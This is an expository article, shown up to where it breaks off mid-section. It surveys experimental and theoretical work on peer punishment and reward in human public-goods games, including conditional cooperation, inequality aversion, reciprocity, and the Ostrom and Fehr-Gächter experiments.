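# Punishment and reward in public-goods games: the experimental evidence from human groups

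## The public-goods game and the free-rider problem

A public-goods game is an experiment in which each member of a group receives a sum of money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common project. The project pays every member equally, including those who put in nothing. A member therefore earns most by keeping everything, while the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. A free rider is a member who contributes little or nothing and still collects a share of the payout. Researchers use the game to model problems such as tax compliance, environmental protection, strikes and teamwork, which *Conditional cooperation* (Gächter, 2006) lists as cases of tension between individual and collective interest.

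When a group plays the game repeatedly, contributions usually fall. Since the late 1990s, many studies have tested a remedy in which members can pay to reduce one another's earnings (peer punishment) or increase them (peer reward). Whether these sanctions raise contributions is a separate question from whether they leave the group with more money after paying for them. A group can contribute more and still end up poorer, because punishment costs both the punisher and the target money.

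### The linear game

In the standard version each of *n* members receives an endowment of *y* tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash. All members choose at the same time how many tokens, *g*, to contribute. Each then earns:

own earnings = *y* − *g* + *a* × (sum of all contributions)

The term *y* − *g* is the money the member kept, and *a* is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member receives for every token anyone contributes. Some experimenters describe the same rule as multiplying the pot by a fixed factor and splitting it equally, so the MPCR is the factor divided by the number of members. Economists call the game linear because the last token contributed yields as much as the first.

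The game is a dilemma only when *a* is below 1 and *a* × *n* is above 1. With *a* below 1, a member who contributes a token gets back less than a token. For someone who cares only about their own money, keeping everything is therefore the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the others do. With *a* × *n* above 1, the same token brings the group as a whole more than a token. If *a* were above 1, even a selfish member would gain by contributing, and there would be no dilemma.

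Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four players, with 20 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.4. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total, so the contributor loses 0.6. The table shows what one player earns by contributing all 20 tokens or keeping them, when each of the other three also contributes all or nothing.

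| Number of the other three who contribute | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by keeping their tokens than by contributing them. Yet when all four players keep their tokens, they earn 20 each instead of the 32 they would earn if everyone contributed fully. A single free rider among three full contributors earns 44, while each contributor earns 24.

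In theory, selfish players still contribute nothing when the game is repeated, as long as everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody will contribute in the last round, so nobody can gain by building goodwill in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players may not reason this way, or may doubt that others do, so experimenters control who meets whom. Under partner matching, the same group stays together for all rounds. Under stranger matching, the experimenter reshuffles the groups every round, and under perfect-stranger matching, no two people meet twice. Partners have a reason to contribute early, since it may draw contributions from the same people later. Strangers have very little such reason, and perfect strangers have none. Gächter reports that partners contribute more than strangers in most experiments, which suggests that some of the cooperation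 among partners is strategic.

### Contributions without sanctions

Players typically begin by giving about half their endowment, though selfish players who understood the game would give nothing from the start. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West pooled 237 games with 17,940 participants. The average first contribution was 49 percent of the endowment, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. Fehr and Gächter summarise an earlier survey by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which covered 12 experiments. Average contributions there began at 40 to 60 percent, but in the last round 73 percent of 1,042 people gave nothing and many of the rest gave close to nothing.

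The matching scheme affects how much people contribute more than whether contributions rise or fall over time. When Fehr and Gächter ran the game without punishment, strangers gave an average of 1.9 of their 20 tokens in the tenth and last round, and partners gave 3.2. Three quarters of the strangers and 53 percent of the partners gave nothing in that round.

In longer games, the decline slows and can reverse temporarily. In *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers*, the average contribution fell from 6.53 tokens to 1.64 by the ninth of 27 successive one-shot games and to 1.07 by the last. About a fifth of the participants were still giving something at the end. In a 40-round experiment in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, contributions in groups without any sanction fell at first, recovered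 about halfway through, and then fell again.

An average can also hide large differences between groups. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran ten rounds of the game with 2,591 villagers in 134 Honduran villages, in fixed and anonymous groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path and rarely came together again. Groups in which about 60 percent of members gave more than the average in the first few rounds were very likely to finish on the high path. Groups fell from the high path to the low one more often than they rose from the low path to the high one, so cooperation was still fragile, but it did not decay in every group.

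Contributions also depend on the setting. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once and found average contributions of 73 percent without punishment. Some of their groups could chat, and some started with the whole endowment already in the common fund. This result is a reason not to treat the standard anonymous game, with no communication, as typical of all cooperation.

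### Conditional cooperation

The leading explanation of the decay starts from the observation that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. This is hard to establish in an ordinary game, because a person who gives nothing might be selfish, or might be willing to cooperate but expect the others not to.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to separate the two. They had 44 students in Zurich play the standard game once, with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Each student first named a single contribution, then filled in a 21-row table stating what they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A roll of a die decided which member of each group would contribute according to their table, while the other three contributed the amounts they had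 first named. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth gave whatever their table specified for an average of 6. Any row could cost real money, and with only one play nobody could gain from a reputation for generosity, so a selfish person had every reason to write zero in all 21 rows.

Half of the students, 22 of the 44, were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen wrote zero throughout. Six raised their contributions until the others reached about 10 tokens and then cut them back, and three fitted none of these patterns. The conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the others. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and fewer than 12 percent of the entries in their tables were above what the others gave.

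The types have held up well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, combined 17 replications covering more than 7,000 people. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but people who gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave were very rare. How strongly people's cooperation depends on what they expect from others seems to vary by country. The University of Bonn (2026) described a global study in which expecting others to cooperate had a very large effect on people's own cooperation in Finland and a much smaller one in Egypt.

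These preferences lead almost automatically to a decline in contributions. Conditional cooperators start out somewhat optimistic, see that the group gave less than they did, and reduce their own contributions, which gives everyone else a reason to do the same. Free riders speed up the decline, but it can happen without them. For example, if every member gives four fifths of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will be at 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth.

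Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this account on 140 people. Each person filled in the contribution table and played ten rounds with changing groups, stating before the outcome of each round what they expected the others to give. The researchers could compare what people gave with what each person's table predicted. Contributions fell mainly because people gave less than they expected from others. Expectations fell too, but in response to the falling contributions, and simulations showed a decline even in a group made up entirely of imperfect conditional cooperators. *The stability of conditional cooperation* likewise concludes that changing beliefs alone cannot explain the decline.

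Some researchers doubt that fairness explains any of this behaviour. They suggest that many players start out confused about where their interest lies and learn from experience that contributing costs them money. Both accounts involve learning, as *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* sets out. Players learn that others are less cooperative than they had hoped in the fairness account, and how their own payoff works in the rival one.

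Burton-Chellew and West found a way to test the confusion account. A player can notice the cost of contributing only if the payments from other members do not drown it out. They measured this by a player's influence, the share of the possible range in earnings that depends on the player's own choice:

influence = (1 − *a*) ÷ [(1 − *a*) + *a* × (*n* − 1)]

In the standard game, this influence is 0.6 ÷ 1.8, or one third. It shrinks as the group or the MPCR grows, and learning should then be slower. Across the 237 games, contributions did fall more slowly where influence was low, as they did when people put money into a "black box" without knowing that other players existed. With three players and an MPCR of 0.4, contributions dropped from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds, while in games with far less influence they finished at just over 50 percent. Burton-Chellew and West also cite experiments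 in which people gave similar amounts when their partners were computers, which kindness toward the partners can hardly explain.

This is strong evidence that confusion plays a part, but it is less convincing as a full explanation, because cooperation can resume when a game restarts. Fischbacher and Gächter point to a 1988 experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which this happened, though players who had learned that keeping the money pays should have continued to keep it. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) found a similar pattern over five years among borrowers in Sierra Leone who were jointly liable for group loans. Repayment slipped during each loan and rebounded when the next one began. Sabin and colleagues attribute the decline to fading motivation and effort. However, lending staff reminded borrowers of their duties before each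 new loan, and groups that did not repay in full lost access to credit, so the parallel with the laboratory game is loose.

### Adding a second stage

In the basic game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by ceasing to contribute, which hurts the other contributors just as much. Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round that let members punish specific individuals, and contributions rose sharply. After everyone has contributed, each member sees what each of the others gave and may assign any of them up to ten punishment points. Each point removes 10 percent of the target's first-stage earnings, down to a minimum of zero. One point costs the punisher 1 token, and the cost rises to 30 tokens for ten points on the same person. Members learn how much punishment they received in total but not who sent it. The computer also lists the other members in a new random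 order each round, so nobody can track one person across rounds and punish them for earlier behavior. In a game with rewards, the second stage works the same way except that members pay to add to someone's earnings.

The impact-to-cost ratio is the number of tokens a sanction takes from or gives to its target for each token spent. At a ratio of 3:1, spending 1 token on punishment removes 3. In Fehr and Gächter's design, the ratio varied with the target's earnings and the number of punishment points assigned. Against a free rider who had earned 44 tokens, the first point cost 1 token and removed 4.4, while ten points cost 30 and removed 44, a ratio of about 1.5:1. A fixed ratio is easier to compare across experiments. Alsobay and colleagues set ratios from 1:1 to 4:1 for punishment and from 0.5:1 to 1.5:1 for reward.

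Net earnings are what members have left after subtracting what they spend on punishments and rewards and what they lose to punishment, and adding any rewards they receive. In the earlier example with one free rider, that member has 44 tokens and the other three have 24 each, for a total of 116. If each contributor spends 2 tokens on punishing the free rider at 3:1, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have brought. The contributors end with 22 each, so the group has 92 tokens instead of 116. If the free rider contributes fully from then on, the total rises to 128 per round, 12 more than before, and the group needs two such rounds to recover the 24 tokens it lost. A reward at 1:1 only moves money between members, while one at a higher ratio increases the group's total.

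Alsobay and colleagues compare net earnings across games using a scale they call normalized efficiency. On this scale, 0 is what the group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everybody contributed everything, with no sanctions in either case. The group in the example scores 0.75 before the punishment and 0.25 after it.

### Money, anonymity and wording

Participants play for real money because saying in a questionnaire that you would contribute, or punish, requires no sacrifice. Fehr and Gächter paid participants an average of $34 for a session of about two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. In Honduras, where rural incomes are about $2 a day, Papamichalis and colleagues paid between $3.75 and $11.09. They also note earlier evidence that higher stakes do not, on average, make people more cooperative.

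Anonymity keeps outside relationships from affecting the game. A participant might otherwise contribute to impress a friend, or avoid punishing someone they will see afterwards. Fehr and Gächter had participants interact only through computers and recruited them by letters to their home addresses, to reduce the chance that friends would sign up together.

Fehr and Gächter also kept the wording of their instructions neutral. They called the public good a "project" and described punishing as assigning "points", since words like "free rider" would have hinted at which behavior the experimenters disapproved of. They observe that strikers, in contrast, call strike breakers "scabs", and they suspect that punishment driven by anger may matter even more outside the laboratory than in it.

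## What theory predicts when punishment or reward is added

If all members care only about their own money and know which round is the last, the chance to punish or reward should change nothing. This follows from backward induction, which starts from the final decision and works back to the first.

In the second stage of the last round, all contributions are already in, and punishing a free rider costs money but earns the punisher nothing, because there is no later round in which the free rider could behave better. A selfish member therefore punishes nobody. The same member also rewards nobody, since the recipient has already contributed and will have no chance to return the favor. Everyone can foresee this in the first stage, so they contribute nothing, just as they would without a second stage. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier round, as in the basic game. Fehr and Gächter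 use it to derive zero contributions and zero punishment in every round of their own design, for partners as well as strangers.

Game theorists call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's choice is the best available at every point in the game, including points that arise only if somebody departs from the plan. This requirement rules out empty threats. Suppose three members announce that they will take 15 tokens from any free rider. If the fourth believes them, contributing is the better choice and nobody has to carry out the threat. But a fourth member who knows that the others are selfish will free ride anyway, because carrying out the threat would cost the others money for no return.

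The prediction also depends on the form of the sanction. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-choice version of the same conflict, can ostracize anyone who defects. In that model, selfish players benefit from ostracizing defectors and can cooperate in every round but the last.

### The deterrence threshold

Selfish members will contribute if they expect to lose more from punishment than they gain by free riding. In the standard game, a lone free rider earns 44 tokens instead of 32, a gain of 12, so the expected deduction must exceed 12. If each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target, the group needs five points, because four remove exactly 12 and leave the free rider indifferent. If each point removes only 1 token, the group needs thirteen. Under Fehr and Gächter's rule, where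 each point removes a tenth of the target's earnings, three points are enough because they remove 13.2 of the 44 tokens. Those three points cost 3 tokens in total if three members assign one each, and 4 if one member assigns all three.

A member who withholds 20 tokens gains (1 − *a*) × 20, where *a* is the MPCR, whatever the others give. Punishment must exceed this gain to deter a selfish member, so the threshold is 12 tokens at an MPCR of 0.4 and 14 at 0.3. At an MPCR of 0.4, each token withheld gains a member 0.6 tokens, so punishment has to rise by more than 0.6 tokens for every token short of full contribution. If the group punishes only those who give less than 10, selfish members will give exactly 10.

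The less likely free riders think punishment is, the larger it must be to deter them. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the deduction would have to exceed 48 tokens, which is more than a lone free rider has. Sousa (2010) found that punishment failed to promote cooperation when it was unlikely to be enforced.

Rewards work through the same difference in earnings, so a member must expect to receive over 12 tokens more in rewards for contributing than for free riding. If everyone contributes, a credible threat of punishment costs the group nothing, whereas the group has to pay rewards every round. If each token spent on rewards gives the recipient one token, each of four contributors would have to send and receive more than 12 tokens per round, and each would be tempted to receive rewards without sending any.

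### The second-order free-rider problem

If the free rider starts contributing 20 tokens, every other member earns 8 tokens more per round. Among partners with at least one round left, a contributor who gets the free rider to do this by paying for all five punishment points therefore comes out ahead. But the other two contributors gain the same 8 tokens without spending anything, so each of the three would prefer that someone else punish. A member who contributes but leaves the cost of punishing to others is a second-order free rider. Punishers do even worse among strangers because, as Sigmund points out in *Punish or perish?* (2007), a reformed free rider's later contributions go entirely to other people.

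Punishment is itself a public good. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that self-interested people will serve their group's interest only if they face individual rewards or penalties. This doesn't explain why self-interested people would pay to provide those incentives, which Sigmund calls a chicken-and-egg problem.

Sigmund also describes how the problem develops in a population where more successful behaviors spread. A few punishers among many free riders have to punish almost everyone they meet. This ruins the punishers but barely hurts the free riders, so punishing cannot spread. When nearly everyone punishes, free riders cannot spread either. But people who contribute without punishing do as well as punishers when there are no free riders, and slightly better when one appears, because they avoid the cost of punishing. Their numbers can grow until too few punishers remain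 to hold free riders back, and the free riders then displace both kinds of contributor.

One remedy would be to punish members who fail to punish free riders. The same problem then recurs, since some people will punish free riders but not the members who let them off. Sigmund adds that, as of 2007, experiments had found no evidence of such higher-order punishment. Another remedy is pool punishment, in which members pay in advance for a fund or authority that does the punishing.

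### Open horizons and uncertain motives

Backward induction starts from a known last round. If members never know whether another round will follow, even selfish people can earn more by contributing, without any punishment stage. Suppose each of the four members contributes 20 tokens per round until someone free rides, after which they all contribute nothing. A free rider earns 44 tokens in that round and 20 in each later round, instead of 32 in every round. Free riding therefore gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in each later round, so contributing is at least as good if the expected number of further rounds is at least one, which is true when the chance of another round is always at least one half.

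Gächter (2014), in *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order*, illustrates the idea with two farmers who agree to respect each other's harvests. Each can keep the agreement because the other could retaliate next season. He argues that such agreements are much harder to sustain in large groups, where members cannot aim their retaliation at the free rider alone. A punishment stage lets them target the free rider, and in an open-ended game a selfish member may find it worthwhile to pay to punish. If each round has a one-half chance of being followed by another, permanently reforming a free rider earns each other member 8 tokens on average, while the punishment points cost 5.

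Universal free riding remains an equilibrium in the open-ended game, so the theory allows contributions but does not predict them. Open-ended play also makes punishment harder to interpret. Fehr and Gächter note that in an earlier experiment by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner, the same people interacted for an unknown number of rounds and could build individual reputations. Punishing could therefore have been profitable, so Fehr and Gächter announced the last round and prevented members from tracking one another.

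Uncertainty about other people's motives can have a similar effect even when everyone knows which round is last. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that selfish players may cooperate for most of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma if each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to reciprocating. Each player then does better by hiding their selfishness until near the end. A selfish member of a public-goods group could likewise punish in early rounds to persuade free riders that the group contains people who always punish.

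People seem to see the value of such a reputation. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, describe an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the experiment, 82 percent of responders demanded higher offers when future proposers could see their record than when nobody could. But concern for reputation gives no reason to punish in the final round of a public-goods game, or among perfect strangers who cannot see one another's past behavior, so punishment in those cases requires some motive other than money.

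### Inequality aversion

One candidate is a dislike of unequal earnings. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), the paper that also contains their survey of 12 experiments, propose that some people will give up money to make payoffs more equal. For person *i* in a group of *n*, with earnings *x*, the utility function is:

*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − [αᵢ ÷ (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − [βᵢ ÷ (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0)

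The first sum adds up how far each other member is ahead of person *i*, and α measures how much *i* dislikes this. The second adds up how far *i* is ahead of each of them, and β measures how much *i* dislikes that. For a selfish person, both α and β are zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no greater than α. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw money away just to stop being ahead. With only two people, someone with an α of 1 would spend a token if it removed at least 2 from a person who was ahead.

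Without punishment, this kind of fairness does little for cooperation. If everyone else gives 20 tokens, a member who gives 19 gains 1 − *a* tokens but moves one token ahead of each of the others, which lowers the member's utility by β. Contributing fully is therefore worthwhile only if *a* + β is at least 1, which in the standard game requires a β of at least 0.6. Even people who meet this condition dislike falling behind a free rider. Fehr and Schmidt show that with four players and an MPCR of 0.4, if even one member has *a* + β below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.

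People with a high α, who strongly dislike earning less than others, are the first to stop contributing in a game without punishment but the most willing to act against a free rider when they can punish. Fehr and Schmidt consider a group with *n′* "conditionally cooperative enforcers", whose *a* + β is at least 1, and otherwise selfish members. Removing one token costs the punisher *c*, which is 1/3 at a ratio of 3:1. If one selfish member gives less than the others, each enforcer removes just enough that the free rider ends up earning the same as the enforcers.

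For the threat to be credible, no enforcer may prefer to punish a little less. Removing one token less has four effects on an enforcer:

- It saves *c* tokens.
- It brings the enforcer closer to the *n* − *n′* − 1 contributors who do not punish, which is worth α*c*(*n* − *n′* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1).
- It leaves the enforcer 1 − *c* tokens behind the free rider, which costs α(1 − *c*) ÷ (*n* − 1).
- It puts the enforcer *c* tokens ahead of each of the other enforcers, which costs β*c*(*n′* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1).

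The enforcer punishes in full if the two losses outweigh the two gains. Rearranging gives the enforcement condition:

*c* < α ÷ [(*n* − 1)(1 + α) − (*n′* − 1)(α + β)]

The table shows this calculation for the standard four-player game at 3:1, with a β of 0.6, when one member keeps all 20 tokens and the others contribute everything.

| Enforcers | α each needs | Tokens each removes | Cost to each | Free rider and enforcers end with |
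|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no α is high enough | 30 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | above 2.4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | above 0.9 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 21.5 |

A lone enforcer gains nothing by punishing. Each token spent brings the enforcer 2 tokens closer to the free rider but 1 token further behind each of the two contributors who do not punish, so the changes cancel out and the enforcer is a token poorer. With two enforcers, the remaining contributor is a second-order free rider who ends with 24 tokens against their 20. The enforcers will accept this only if α, their dislike of being behind, is above 2.4. With three enforcers, no other contributor ends up ahead of them, so a much weaker dislike of being behind is enough. With either two or three enforcers, the total deduction (24 or 22.5 tokens, respectively) is well above the threshold of 12, so selfish members contribute.

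Fehr and Schmidt estimated how common enforcers are from behavior in ultimatum games. They assumed that 10 percent of people have an α of 4, 30 percent an α of 1, and the rest 0.5 or 0, and that everyone with an α of at least 1 has a β of 0.6. They also simplified Fehr and Gächter's cost schedule to a ratio of 5:1, at which one enforcer with an α of 4, or two with an α of 1, are enough. A random group of four then has a 61 percent chance of being able to sustain full contributions, compared with under 3 percent without punishment. Fehr and Schmidt consider this roughly consistent with the high contributions that Fehr and Gächter observed. At 3:1, the same assumptions give a chance of only about 20 percent, so the model implies that cooperation depends heavily on the price of punishment.

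These percentages are sensitive to the assumed distribution of α and β. Ultimatum offers of an equal split imply only that β is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6, the value at which enforcers become willing to contribute in the standard game. A value of 0.55 would fit the offers equally well, but the group would then have no enforcers. The assumed correlation between α and β is also doubtful. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, found no correlation between the two parameters across 289 estimates from 40 articles. If α and β were independent in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, the 61 percent would fall to about 22 percent.

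Nunnari and Pozzi estimate the average α at 0.47 and the average β at 0.33, both well below what an enforcer needs at 3:1. These averages don't show how many people have much higher values, and Nunnari and Pozzi report large differences between individuals. They also found higher values of α in strategic games than in simple choices about dividing money. Still, their results make it unlikely that inequality aversion alone would give most groups enough enforcers at 3:1.

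Experiments can test several of the model's predictions. Contributions should fall when punishment becomes more expensive or the MPCR declines, and should be harder to sustain when the project benefits some members more than others. Once members believe the threat of punishment, they should contribute and nobody should have to punish. The model is less specific about how much they will contribute, because any common amount from 0 to 20 can be an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt appeal to the idea that full contribution is the natural choice. They also acknowledge that the model describes final behavior and cannot explain how behavior changes from round to round.

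### Reciprocity

In reciprocity models, people punish because someone treated them unkindly, and money matters mainly as a sign of how they were treated. The economist Matthew Rabin proposed the first such model in 1993, for games between two people. An action is unkind if it deliberately gives the other person less than an equitable payoff. The victim gets satisfaction from harming the person responsible, and will pay to do so if the satisfaction exceeds the cost. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, and separately Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher, later extended the approach to other games.

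In an ordinary public-goods game, a free rider earns more than the contributors and treats them unkindly, so aversion to inequality and the desire to retaliate against unkindness both lead to punishment. Fehr and Schmidt add that their inequality-aversion parameters, α and β, could also represent a reaction to intentions, because people usually judge intentions by how unequal the result is. The theories make different predictions only when unkindness and unequal earnings do not occur together, or when punishment cannot reduce the inequality.

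| Situation | Inequality aversion | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment at 1:1 or worse | No punishment | Punishment possible |
| A random device sets a member's low contribution | Punishment, as for a deliberate choice | Little or no punishment |
| A full contributor is ahead through luck | Punishment possible | No punishment |
| The free rider has already dropped to the punisher's earnings | Punishment stops | Punishment may continue |

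The 1:1 case is the cleanest test, because each token spent lowers the punisher's earnings as much as the target's and leaves the gap between them unchanged. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma that Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) used for this test in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, about 60 percent of cooperators still paid to punish defectors. For the random-device case, Fehr and Schmidt cite an ultimatum experiment by the psychologist Sally Blount. Some people rejected unequal offers that a random device had made, but responders demanded more when a person had chosen the offer, which suggests that people respond both to unequal outcomes and to the intentions behind them.

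Versions of inequality aversion also differ in whom they predict people will punish. In a model by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, people compare their earnings with the group average. A cooperator can lower that average equally well by punishing a defector or another cooperator, and would choose whichever was cheaper. Falk and colleagues made it cheaper to punish cooperators, so this model predicted that cooperators would punish only other cooperators, while Fehr and Schmidt's model and the reciprocity models predicted that they would punish defectors.

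None of these fairness theories gives free riders a reason to punish contributors. They would have to be spiteful, which Falk and colleagues define as valuing other people's losses regardless of how those people behaved. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can represent a taste for being ahead with a negative β. But in a group of four, where each unit spent on punishment takes three from the target, a free rider would need a β of −1.5 or lower to punish a contributor, and Fehr and Schmidt regard values that extreme as implausible.

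### Strong reciprocity and its evolutionary rivals

Fehr and Henrich define strong reciprocity as a willingness to pay to reward fair behavior and punish unfair behavior without any present or future economic gain. They distinguish it from reciprocal altruism, in which people help others only when they expect to benefit in the long run. In an anonymous game played once, a reciprocal altruist never punishes, while a strong reciprocator may. Carpenter (2009) applies the idea to work teams and argues that a team can police itself only if contributing becomes a norm and some members are willing to punish violations at their own expense.

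Such a tendency to punish is puzzling from an evolutionary point of view because second-order free riders, who contribute but leave the punishing to others, do better than punishers. Sigmund reviews several possible solutions. Groups with many punishers may have survived conflicts that destroyed other groups. Punishers may have benefited from interacting mostly with neighbors, whose behavior they could change. People also tend to copy the majority, which could keep punishment common once it was widespread but would make it harder for punishment to spread when rare. In another model, people can stay out of the joint project. When free riders take over, participation collapses, and a small group of contributors who punish can then do better than those who stay out.

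The rival view is that punishment in one-shot games needs no special explanation. On this account, our ancestors lived in small groups where they met the same people repeatedly and had reputations to protect, so punishing a cheat usually benefited the punisher. Anonymous encounters were rare, and the anger that served people well in lasting relationships now leads them to punish strangers in a laboratory, even though they gain nothing from it there.

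Fehr and Henrich, who reject this view, reply that people distinguish well between one-time and repeated interactions. Participants contribute more when groups stay together, and about 80 percent of 172 students said they would be much angrier at a long-term partner who cheated them than at a stranger. In a two-person game, people cut back on punishment and reward as soon as the cost rose fivefold, which is hard to explain by blind anger. Doubts about the instructions don't explain the results either, since 96 percent of 120 people in one-shot public-goods experiments said they had believed that they would meet new partners each round and remain anonymous.

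These findings are strong evidence against the idea that people mistake a single encounter for a lasting relationship, but weaker evidence against a milder version of the misfire account, in which people know the difference but still feel enough anger toward a stranger to spend a few tokens punishing them. A tendency that evolved in repeated encounters could weaken among strangers without disappearing. Fehr and Henrich object that defenders of the misfire account have never stated it precisely enough to test. This objection leaves the milder version unproven but doesn't refute it.

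## Experiments that switch punishment on and off

Selfish players who know which round is the last should ignore a punishment stage, because nobody will pay to use it. Researchers can test this prediction by having people play the same game with and without the stage. If people contribute more with the stage, either some players are willing to punish at a loss or some believe that others are.

### Fines on a shared resource

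Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, ran an early test of this kind, using a common-pool resource instead of a public good. It is hard to keep people out of a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, forest or irrigation system, and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. Members are tempted to take too much rather than give too little, but the conflict is otherwise much the same as in a public-goods game, since restraint costs one member money and benefits the rest of the group.

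Each of eight players divided some tokens between an outside market, which paid a fixed return, and the shared resource. In the payoff rule that Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, sets out, a player who put *x* of their *e* tokens into the resource earned:

own earnings = *w* × (*e* − *x*) + (*x* ÷ *T*) × *F*(*T*)

Here *w* is the fixed return, *T* is the number of tokens the whole group put into the resource, and *F*(*T*) is the total yield, which players shared in proportion to the tokens they put in. Extra tokens gave a player a larger share of the yield but lowered the return on everyone's tokens. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the resource, but selfish players were predicted to put in 8 each, or 64 in total.

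The yield was a quadratic function of *T*, so these two totals determine how much overuse reduced the group's earnings. The group's extra earnings, beyond what the same tokens would have earned in the outside market, are proportional to *T* × (72 − *T*). At 64 tokens, these extra earnings are just under 40 percent of their maximum. Beyond 72 tokens, the group would have earned more by putting every token in the outside market.

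*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarizes the results. When each player had 10 tokens and could neither talk nor impose fines, groups earned 37 percent of the maximum, close to the prediction for selfish players. With 25 tokens each, players could do far more damage, and groups earned −3 percent.

The researchers tested fines with 25 tokens per player, the endowment at which overuse was worst. After ten rounds without fines, players could pay a fee to reduce another player's earnings. Across experiments, fees ranged from 5 to 20 cents and fines from 10 to 80 cents. Players imposed many fines, although theory predicts none, and they imposed more when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. Most of the fines fell on the heaviest users.

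| What players with 25 tokens could do | Percent of maximum earned | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3 | No fines |
| Fine one another | 39 | Gain wiped out |
| Talk before each round | 62 | No fines |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85 | 69 |

Fines alone did not help the groups. Even before fees and fines, they earned 39 percent, about what selfish players should have earned, and these costs used up the gain. Talking helped much more. Players broke their agreements in only 13 percent of decisions, although nothing bound them to what they had agreed. Groups that talked once and could then impose fines kept 69 percent, compared with 62 percent for groups that talked before every round and had no fines. This is weak evidence that fines added anything to talk, because the difference is small and the groups also differed in how often they talked.

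Groups that discussed and adopted their own system of fines earned the most, at 93 percent of the maximum, or about 90 percent after the fines were deducted. But only four of the six groups given this choice adopted fines, and those four may have been more cooperative to begin with. The two that reached no agreement earned 56 percent.

These experiments showed that people will pay to fine one another, but not that they will do so at a net loss. Players did not know how many rounds were left and could track each member's record, so fining someone could be profitable. Fehr and Gächter note that players based their fines on one another's reputations. Fines also began only after ten rounds, so their effect is hard to separate from that of experience.

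### Ten rounds with punishment and ten without

Fehr and Gächter's public-goods experiment removed both opportunities for profit. It also controlled for experience by reversing the order of play in some sessions.

The participants were 112 students in Zurich, from many fields other than economics. In three sessions, 72 played as strangers, and in two others, 40 played as partners in ten fixed groups. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, so the researchers could compare each person's behavior under both conditions. Two stranger sessions and one partner session began with punishment, and the others began without it. During the first ten rounds, nobody knew that a second set would follow, so expecting it could not affect their play.

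The price of punishment rose with the number of points that one member assigned to the same person:

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost in tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Under this schedule, severe punishment cost much less when several people shared it. A single punisher paid 12 tokens to assign six points, whereas three punishers who assigned two points each paid 6 tokens in total. Group members could not coordinate, however, because they decided at the same time and could not talk.

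The contribution figures in Fehr and Gächter's 2000 article match those in their 1999 working paper. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All rounds, without punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, without punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

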